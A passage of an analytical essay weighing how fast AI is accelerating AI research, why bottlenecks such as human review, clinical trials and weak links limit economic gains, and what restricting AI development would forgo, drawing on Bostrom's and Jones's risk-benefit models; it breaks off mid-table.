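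Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling each researcher's work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. At the growth rates Ord cites, compute grows fourfold a year, which is 2 doublings, and algorithms improve threefold, which is about 1.6 doublings, for a total of 3.6. Twice that pace is 7.2 doublings a year. If compute still provides only 2, algorithms must provide 5.2, or about 3.3 times as many as before.

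Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so Cotra suggests that the required increase may now be around tenfold, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's employees informally report about twelvefold help from the company's internal models.

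People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, and a more direct measure gives a lower figure. METR (2026) examined the eightfold increase in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce. If coding used to take half of their time, a standard formula gives an overall gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. AI's help with other parts of research might close the large gap between 2.8 and 10, or Cotra's chain of assumptions might exaggerate how much help a doubling requires.

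### Whether the acceleration is only reinforcement learning arriving late

The strongest rival explanation is from nostalgebraist, who suspects that reinforcement learning caused both OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second, separate acceleration, OpenAI, which sped up first, should by now be improving at about four times its original pace. Instead, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and has improved at a steady rate since.

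OpenAI's later results fit this objection fairly well. Its best score on Epoch AI's public index rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 166 in autumn 2026, or about 14 points a year, the same pace as before. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily. If the agents had doubled the company's rate of progress, its public scores would probably show some sign of it, unless the gains are still limited to unreleased models.

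METR accepts part of the objection. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, and that METR credits AI mainly with the present pace. The disagreement is over why Anthropic is still moving so fast a year later, and the redacted evidence bears on that question. The faster fall in pretraining loss that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found at OpenAI also suggests that something besides reinforcement learning improved in 2026, though catching up on delayed pretraining could produce the same pattern.

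If Anthropic's pace keeps rising, that would count against nostalgebraist's view, because adopting reinforcement learning late can explain only a one-time speedup. Better public data would also help settle the question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, and gives Anthropic's current figures.

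### Naam's doubts and Davidson's reading

Ramez Naam, a futurist who correctly predicted the fall in the price of solar power, estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology. If his measure of strength corresponds to r, his estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the one before, so a doubling that took six months would be followed by one that took eight years.

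Several observations support Naam's case. Real research is harder than the tests AI does well on, and large increases in measures such as the amount of code written lead to much smaller increases in useful results. Developers have also needed exponentially more chips, money and researchers to maintain a steady pace of progress. Naam argues that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing as ideas get harder to find.

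That last argument explains how AI could do most of the research without causing an explosion. Suppose research gets twice as hard every year and AI doubles the amount of research done each year. The rate of progress would stay the same, whereas without AI it would halve each year.

In his September essay, Naam wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR's findings weakened that part of his argument, at least for Anthropic. They did not refute the rest, because a company can double its speed once and then stay at the new speed, or even slow down. The loop can sustain itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as quickly. Naam says better data could change his mind.

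Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links and considers what METR's findings imply about each. The first link is how much additional research labour a better model provides. Anthropic's models improved by about two years' worth of earlier progress and seem to have provided far more labour than Davidson expected from an improvement of that size, so he now thinks this link is much stronger.

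The next link is between labour and total research effort, and a shortage of compute for experiments could weaken it. On the most extreme view, extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while growth in training compute did not speed up, which is evidence against that view. It is only weak evidence against the milder possibility that a lack of compute would stop progress from accelerating beyond several times today's pace. Some algorithms also work only at large scale, so AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might never discover them. Davidson therefore changes his view of this link only slightly.

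The last link is how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up because reinforcement learning was an unusually productive discovery, then AI labour contributed less than METR thinks, but the same research effort produced more progress. As Davidson argues, anyone who accepts that progress sped up has to raise their estimate of at least one link, unless hiring or experimental compute also grew faster.

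Davidson concludes that self-sustaining acceleration has become more likely but that the evidence is not overwhelming. That seems about right, since the published figures cover one company for one year, and a doubling of speed is compatible with r being above or below 1. He also expects AI progress to become two to three times faster if AI takes over all AI research, even if progress never accelerates after that. At three times today's pace, what would now take a decade would take a little over three years.

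## Whether more capable AI makes society better off in proportion

Most of the things people value come from long processes, and AI speeds up some steps far more than others. If AI took over AI research and progress became two to three times faster, as Davidson expects, improvements in people's lives would not necessarily speed up as much.

### A process with one slow step

If a job takes 100 days and AI makes 90 percent of the work 100 times faster, that part shrinks from 90 days to 0.9, but the other 10 days don't change. The job now takes 10.9 days, so it runs about 9 times faster. An infinitely fast AI would still leave 10 days of work, so the job can never run more than 10 times faster. Making the AI's part 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save less than one more day. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

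Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied similar reasoning to whole economies. They started from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Machines made food cheap, but people did not eat many times more of it, so they spent more of their income on services such as teaching and nursing, where productivity rises slowly. Growth then depends more and more on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

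In one version of their model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Automation approaches 100 percent, but the economy grows at a steady rate. They also show that bottlenecks within research can prevent the explosive growth described earlier.

Charles Jones, one of the three, calls the slow steps weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer calculates instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's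 essay, suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is zero, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. If σ is 1 or more, infinite productivity in a single task makes total output infinite. The table shows the factor by which output rises.

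| Tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Tasks worth 95 percent of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so even unlimited free office work, which they treat as roughly half of all paid work, would raise output by only about a fifth. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives the same ceiling as the 100-day job. With σ at 0.75, the gains are enormous. Economists estimate σ from past economies, in which no machine could do most office work, so they can't be sure that 0.3 will stay accurate.

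The calculation also holds the output of every other task fixed. If office workers who were no longer needed became nurses and builders, output would rise by more than a fifth.

Jones adds that weak links may bring forward the harms of AI while delaying its benefits, because a chain is useful only when every link works, and an attacker needs to break just one. A model that is superhuman only at software engineering might do little for national income and still help somebody hack a bank or a virology laboratory.

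### If AI takes over the slow steps too

AI may eventually automate more than 90 percent of the work. If it also takes over 5 of the remaining 10 days in a 100-day process, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times. If it leaves only one day of human work, the maximum is 100 times. Automating the last steps therefore raises the limit far more than automating the first ones, so modest gains from automating most of a process are a poor guide to the gains from automating nearly all of it.

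Jones and Tonetti's historical results support this reply. They estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the productivity of American businesses would have grown 87 percent less by 2023. Better machines for the old tasks would have added little, because the tasks still done by people would have limited growth. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks, which is what AI developers are trying to do.

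Their forecasts depend on how quickly this continues. If AI follows the pattern of American business as a whole, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. In this case, whether the last tasks can ever be automated makes no visible difference for 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

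Both forecasts rest on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the resulting rate of automation, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes their disagreement largely to how seriously each group takes weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

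If AI is removing the slow steps, people should need fewer hours to check and complete each product, and the gap between work started and work finished should narrow with each generation of tools. Wages should also shrink as a share of national income, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's full-automation case. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers received 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. But the share was falling long before ChatGPT, so the record low is weak evidence about AI.

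### Code written and software released

Software is the best test so far, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

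| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing a product, especially review. Their results imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti assume.

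The gap between commits and releases has widened with newer tools. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, so releases rose more than a quarter as much as commits did. With all three generations of tools, releases rose only a sixth as much. By this measure, AI's ability to write code has grown faster than its ability to do the later steps needed for a release.

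The effect on users was smaller still. Developers published more new apps in several of the four large app stores the team examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need more time to find them.

The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where finding customers is not a problem. It also appeared in May 2026, before the best current models were released. Repeating it would be one of the most useful tests of whether the human bottleneck is easing.

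### Whole projects and easy questions

The Remote Labor Index is more encouraging, because it counts only finished work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as product design, architecture and video animation. An AI agent succeeds on a project if evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

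Suppose a client has a project that would take a freelancer 30 hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes 3 hours. The client tries AI first and hires the freelancer if the AI fails.

| AI's success rate | Average human hours per project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30 | 1 |
| 2.5 percent | 32.3 | 0.9 |
| 41.3 percent | 20.6 | 1.5 |
| 90 percent | 6 | 5 |
| 100 percent | 3 | 10 |

Trying AI first wasted time at the 2025 success rate, but at the 2026 rate it saves about a third of the human work. The speed-up more than triples as the success rate rises from 41 to 90 percent, so the largest benefits on this kind of work may still be ahead. Above 90 percent, checking takes up at least half of the remaining human time, and the client gains more from quicker checks than from a more capable model.

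It is hard to stop checking AI's work, because models that can do very difficult tasks still fail at some easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Misreading images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these mistakes than with text.

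The team built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. Even so, a model that gets each easy step right 97 percent of the time has only a 54 percent chance of completing 20 such steps without a mistake.

Inconsistency makes it especially hard to stop checking a model's answers. If a model always failed at reading charts, a company could give the charts to a person and trust the model with the rest. But if it fails on one version of a question and succeeds on another, someone has to check every answer, and that takes nearly as long when one answer in 300 is wrong as when one in 30 is.

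### From a molecule to a medicine

Opponents of restricting AI mention medicine more often than any other benefit, and developing a drug takes many steps. In *How to improve R&D productivity*, Paul and colleagues (2010) estimated how long each stage typically takes and how likely a project is to get through it.

| Stage | Years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound that affects the chosen target in the body | 1 | 80 percent |
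| Turning it into a promising design | 1.5 | 75 percent |
| Improving the design | 2 | 85 percent |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 1 | 69 percent |
| Phase I trial, mainly for safety, in a small group | 1.5 | 54 percent |
| Phase II trial, for first signs that the drug works | 2.5 | 34 percent |
| Phase III trial, for proof in a large group | 2.5 | 70 percent |
| Review by regulators and launch | 1.5 | 91 percent |

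In the 2010 figures, the stages add up to 13.5 years, and only about 4 percent of projects reach patients. The clinical stages have probably become harder since then. The 2010 figures imply that drugs took 8 years to get from the start of Phase I to approval, and that about 12 percent succeeded. BIO, an American industry association, found that between 2011 and 2020 this took an average of 10.5 years and 7.9 percent succeeded.

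AI has shortened the first three stages. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, says it typically takes 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to having a compound ready for safety tests, instead of the 4.5 years in the table. That would cut the total from 13.5 years to between 10 and 10.5. Even if AI reduced the time before the first human trial to zero, development would still take 8 years, making it only 1.7 times as fast.

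AI could do more good by reducing failures. If better choices of target doubled the Phase II success rate from 34 to 68 percent, twice as many drugs would reach patients from the same number of trials, even if no trial became shorter. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I, far above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase II, close to the usual rate. These results suggest that AI is good at designing safe molecules, but they don't yet show that it can predict which ones will cure a disease. Ten trials are too few to settle this, since the true Phase II success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

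Later results are mixed. Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a Phase II trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could exhale 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. Only 18 patients received that dose, so a larger trial has to confirm the result. In May 2025, Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

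In December 2025, the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in Phase III trials. The drug's designers combined machine learning with simulations of how molecules bind, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition. It went through the usual sequence of human trials.

More effective drugs could shorten clinical trials, as Amodei argues. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well could be tested on 500 people instead of 2,000. But ruling out rare side effects still takes a large trial. To be 95 percent confident that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case. A drug that people take for decades may also do harm that shows up only after years, however well AI designed it.

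### From a theorem to a product

AI's mathematical results in the autumn of 2026 are among the strongest evidence that its abilities are not levelling off. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*). The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computing. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites the resolution of another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations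 of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

Few of these results will change daily life soon. The Unique Games Conjecture, for example, implies that for many planning and scheduling problems, no fast method can reliably do even slightly better than the standard approximations. This helps programmers decide where to stop looking for better methods, but it does not improve anyone's timetable.

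Mathematics has often taken decades or longer to become useful. The mathematician Johann Radon worked out in 1917 how to reconstruct an object from measurements along lines through it. Doctors first used a CT scanner, which relies on this principle, on a patient in 1971. Part of the delay came from poor communication, since the physicist Allan Cormack solved the problem again in the 1960s before learning of Radon's work. RSA encryption, invented in 1977, relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763.

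The path can be shorter in biology. In 2012, researchers showed that they could program CRISPR to cut chosen stretches of DNA. Eleven years later, regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for inherited blood disorders.

AI could remove some of these delays. A model that had read Radon's paper might have pointed Cormack to it in seconds. But somebody would still have had to build the scanner, test it and persuade hospitals to buy it.

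Some discoveries spread much faster than others. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones notes that an improved algorithm can reach billions of people very quickly. A new drug must first be tested in trials and manufactured, and a new kind of power plant needs land, permits and years of construction. AI's discoveries are therefore likely to reach the public first through software, and later in the fields where the promised benefits are largest.

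Even in mathematics, human checking can become the slow step. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with proofs that a computer could verify. That left roughly 400 manuscripts for people to read. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error.

### What the productivity figures show

American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. We would expect faster growth if AI were already making the economy much more productive, but AI may not be the cause.

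Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in productivity mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They find that AI use is growing quickly but most companies still use it lightly or not at all. One such earlier cause, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, is that companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later let them go, which raised output per worker without any new technology.

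Others see the beginning of an AI boom. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies entered a "harvest phase". His theory is that companies first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, so measured productivity stays low for years and then rises. Productivity followed roughly this path after the introduction of electric motors. The theory is plausible, but it makes AI's early effects hard to test because both weak and strong productivity figures fit it.

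The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. Fortune (2024) published his inputs. He expected AI to have a meaningful effect on 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and to save about 14 percent on each, which gives

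0.046 × 0.14 = 0.0064, or about 0.64 percent.

Acemoglu's published figure, calculated from unrounded inputs, is 0.66 percent more output from the same labour and capital after ten years, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. MIT Sloan estimates the effect on GDP at about 1 percent over the decade. He has not raised the forecast since. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gave his estimate in June as 0.55 percent.

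National statistics can't yet show whether Acemoglu is right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that productivity had risen 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, then revised the figure to 2.4 percent. That revision of 0.3 percentage points is about five times the annual effect he predicts.

Acemoglu's inputs are easier to check, and some of them now look low. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares his forecast with estimates based on how people use Anthropic's models. In both, AI can reach tasks that account for about a fifth of all wages. But in the laboratory experiments Acemoglu relied on, AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. With the higher figures, AI would add 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points to productivity growth every year, the largest surge since the 1990s.

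Those higher estimates are probably too optimistic. They assume that time saved on a task turns into extra output, but the software study shows that much of the gain can be lost before it does. If other industries lose a similar proportion, the true effect would be well below 0.7 points a year but could still be several times Acemoglu's figure. He was probably too pessimistic about AI's effect on individual tasks, but the bottlenecks may make his forecast for the whole economy more accurate than his assumptions about tasks.

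Spending on AI is much easier to see than the benefits of using it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts investment in data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American GDP. Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the boom in this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The extra spending came to 1.3 percent of GDP, but about three quarters of it went on imports, which don't count as American output. The effect is about 0.6 percent if the accompanying rise in share prices is included.

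These figures measure the effect of building AI. Spending $840 billion on machines that proved useless would raise GDP in much the same way for a while. The benefits of using AI would appear in productivity. Furman thinks a small increase has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### What GDP leaves out

Some of AI's benefits would not appear in GDP even if economists could measure GDP perfectly, because it counts what people pay for. If a woman stops paying an accountant $200 because a free chatbot helps her with her taxes, GDP falls by $200, although she is better off.

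Economists try to measure such gains with consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. The technology site Virtual Uncle cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. That is about half a percent of GDP, more than Furman's estimate for the effect of building data centres. Such figures are rough because they usually depend on asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service.

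GDP also doesn't show who gains. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, although large job losses have not appeared in the economy as a whole. AI may not be the only reason, but if it is a major one, tools that make older programmers more productive are also reducing jobs for younger ones.

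The largest benefit that GDP leaves out is health. Suppose AI-assisted research gave every American one more year of healthy life, and each person valued that year at $100,000. The total would be about $34 trillion, roughly as much as the country produces in a year. GDP would include drug sales and the work people did in the extra year, but not the value they placed on being alive. It might even fall in some years if a cheap cure replaced decades of expensive treatment.

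Conversable Economist suggests that better health may matter more to people than anything AI does for economic growth. Amodei's prediction of a century of medical progress in a decade could therefore be compatible with modest GDP growth. Slow growth is not evidence for or against large medical benefits, and new drugs would still have to go through human trials.

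## What restricting AI development would forgo

Anyone who proposes to slow AI down has to count delayed or forgone cures and income as a loss. The size of that loss depends on what a restriction stops, how long it lasts, and whether developers can catch up afterwards.

### The argument in five premises

Opponents of restriction seldom set out their whole argument. A reasonable reconstruction is:

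1. If governments do not interfere, developers will keep making AI more capable.
2. More capable AI will bring the public large benefits.
3. People could not get those benefits as soon from models that already exist.
4. A restriction would delay the benefits or prevent them.
5. What people lose in this way is worth more than the harm the restriction prevents.

Therefore, governments should not restrict AI development.

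For a temporary restriction, none of the premises needs unbounded benefits. A distant ceiling matters only for judging a permanent ban.

Even if AI's benefits were infinite, we would still have to compare delay with the risk of extinction, because extinction would destroy those benefits too. Unbounded benefits would matter most to someone who wanted to skip premise 5, on the grounds that no finite harm could outweigh them and so there is nothing to compare. Andreessen comes close to this argument when he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

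Premises 3 and 4 deserve more attention than they get. If organisations need decades to make full use of existing models, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, much of AI's future benefit does not depend on stronger models. Where there is already a backlog of new drugs awaiting trials, a short pause in discovery may not delay any treatments.

### Lost for good or only delayed

A cure that arrives a year late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, but it comes too late for the people who die during that year. A temporary delay therefore forgoes roughly the benefits AI would have provided during the delay, while a permanent ban forgoes all the benefits it would ever have provided.

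A delay could also turn into a permanent loss. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances through better chips, which come slowly, and rising investment, which depends on momentum. Because investors would lose confidence during a pause and restarting would be hard, wolajacy concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a delay could also become permanent for political reasons, because officials who find the launch of a powerful AI frightening today may find it just as frightening on every later date.

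Other people worry that progress would resume too quickly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies would keep finding better algorithms while a limit kept them from using the results. When the limit ended, they could catch up very fast. The same pause can't both end the momentum of AI development and lead to a rapid catch-up, so an opponent has to say which outcome to expect. A long halt that frightened investors might end the momentum, while a short one that left research running would more likely lead to a catch-up.

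There is a little evidence about mild restrictions. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using new models for AI research and delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors did not react as if the momentum were over.

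The benefits forgone also depend on whether a rule limits the training of stronger models or the use of existing ones. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, notes that a waiting period could block release to customers, use inside the company, or further training. If it blocks only the use of a new model for AI research, a hospital can use that model immediately, and only its successors are delayed. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the compute that companies use to improve AI, without limiting safety work or outside access. Companies could then use some of the spare chips to serve more customers, so the public might get more from AI in the short run.

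Most people who want to slow AI want to keep these uses. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the judgement that almost everyone who signed an open letter on the subject wants better chatbots, doctors and science. But Bostrom worries, among other things, that badly designed regulation could slow useful applications while doing nothing about the serious risks.

### Two papers by Nick Bostrom

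The best-known argument for patience is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argues that avoiding extinction matters far more than avoiding delay. Stars are burning energy that a spacefaring civilisation could use, so every year of delay means an enormous number of happy lives that nobody will live. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, for example, 1 percent of that is 10 million.

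The argument works only for someone who gives moral weight to people who do not exist yet, because everyone now alive would be dead long before the 10 million years passed.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today and reaches a very different result. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

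The simplest version of the model has three inputs:

- People alive today have 40 more years to live on average. Life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.
- If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
- If it goes badly, with probability x, everybody dies at once.

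Launching superintelligence immediately then gives people more years on average than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The formula for any other benefit is

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (years left without AI / years left if AI succeeds)

The real choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to wait while safety research lowers the risk:

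best delay = (1/r) × ln(p × (m + r) / (m − n))

The parts are:

- p, the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and r, the rate at which safety work reduces it;
- m, the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, which is 1/40;
- n, the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400.

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, waiting has no net benefit. The table shows the effect of shrinking the benefit. The last column assumes a risk of 20 percent today that halves every year.

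| Years left if AI succeeds | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97 percent | 2.6 years |
| 60 | 33 percent | 4.1 years |
| 50 | 20 percent | 4.8 years |
| 41 | 2 percent | 7.9 years |

Bostrom considers gains to 1,400 and to 60 years. The figures for 50 and 41 years, and the whole last column, are new calculations using the paper's formulas.

The 97 percent limit therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI will defeat ageing. If AI instead added ten years to everyone's life, which would still be one of the greatest achievements in medicine, a risk above 20 percent would be too high. Slow clinical trials matter much less than the size of the benefit. If the treatments took ten years to arrive after AI was launched successfully, the limit would fall only from 97 to about 96 percent.

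The best delay changes much less than the acceptable risk does. Even if AI adds only one year of life, the best delay in this example is about eight years, because by then the risk has fallen below 0.1 percent. Someone who thinks AI's benefits are modest should want more caution, but not necessarily a permanent ban.

The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1/40 a year means about 560,000 deaths a day in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the 170,000 that Bostrom cites. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people will not die soon. With the actual death rate, the best delay in the first row rises from 2.6 years to about four.

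More elaborate versions of the model add a preference for earlier benefits, a better quality of life after success, and reluctance to gamble. These changes move the dates but rarely produce very long waits. Bostrom also argues that safety research will go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version with safety tests, the pause ends when the results are good enough rather than on a fixed date.

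### Objections to counting only the living

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had long admired Bostrom's work on extinction, but the new paper dismayed him. In *Full speed ahead!*, he first objects that it leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the wider analysis for later, but Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which half of a question they publish first. If future people count even slightly, the loss from extinction would be far greater than the lives of those now alive, and the earlier argument for patience regains much of its force.

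Häggström also objects that the model assumes people want to maximise their own healthy years. Many care what happens to humanity after their deaths, and few would accept a large chance of dying soon in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom partly answers this with a version of the model that gives less weight to each additional year. At the setting Bostrom uses, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, which lowers the now-or-never limit only to about 93 percent if the future is not discounted. But that setting comes from studies of ordinary medical choices and may not apply to a gamble on this scale. If a person would not accept more than a 10 percent chance of death for any length of life, their limit is 10 percent however much AI can offer.

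Bostrom argues that concern for others roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want slower AI development for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want it faster for their grandparents' sake. This does not answer Häggström, who cares about generations not yet born.

The objection about consent is harder to answer. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent. The objection is especially difficult because Bostrom shows that people's interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, while the young and healthy do better with a later date. No launch date is best for everyone, so averaging people's interests can't determine who should choose it. Bostrom does say that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

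### How much extra income is worth

Besides longer life, the main benefit AI could bring is higher income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, the economist whose work on weak links appears above, asked how much risk higher income justifies. In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year people use it. He assumes that a year of life is worth about six times a person's annual consumption, and that society can stop using AI at any time and keep the income it has gained.

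Society should continue as long as

growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption

With these numbers, it should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they have more to lose and value extra consumption less, so this point always comes. How soon depends on how quickly that value falls.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to welfare | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
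|---|---|---|---|
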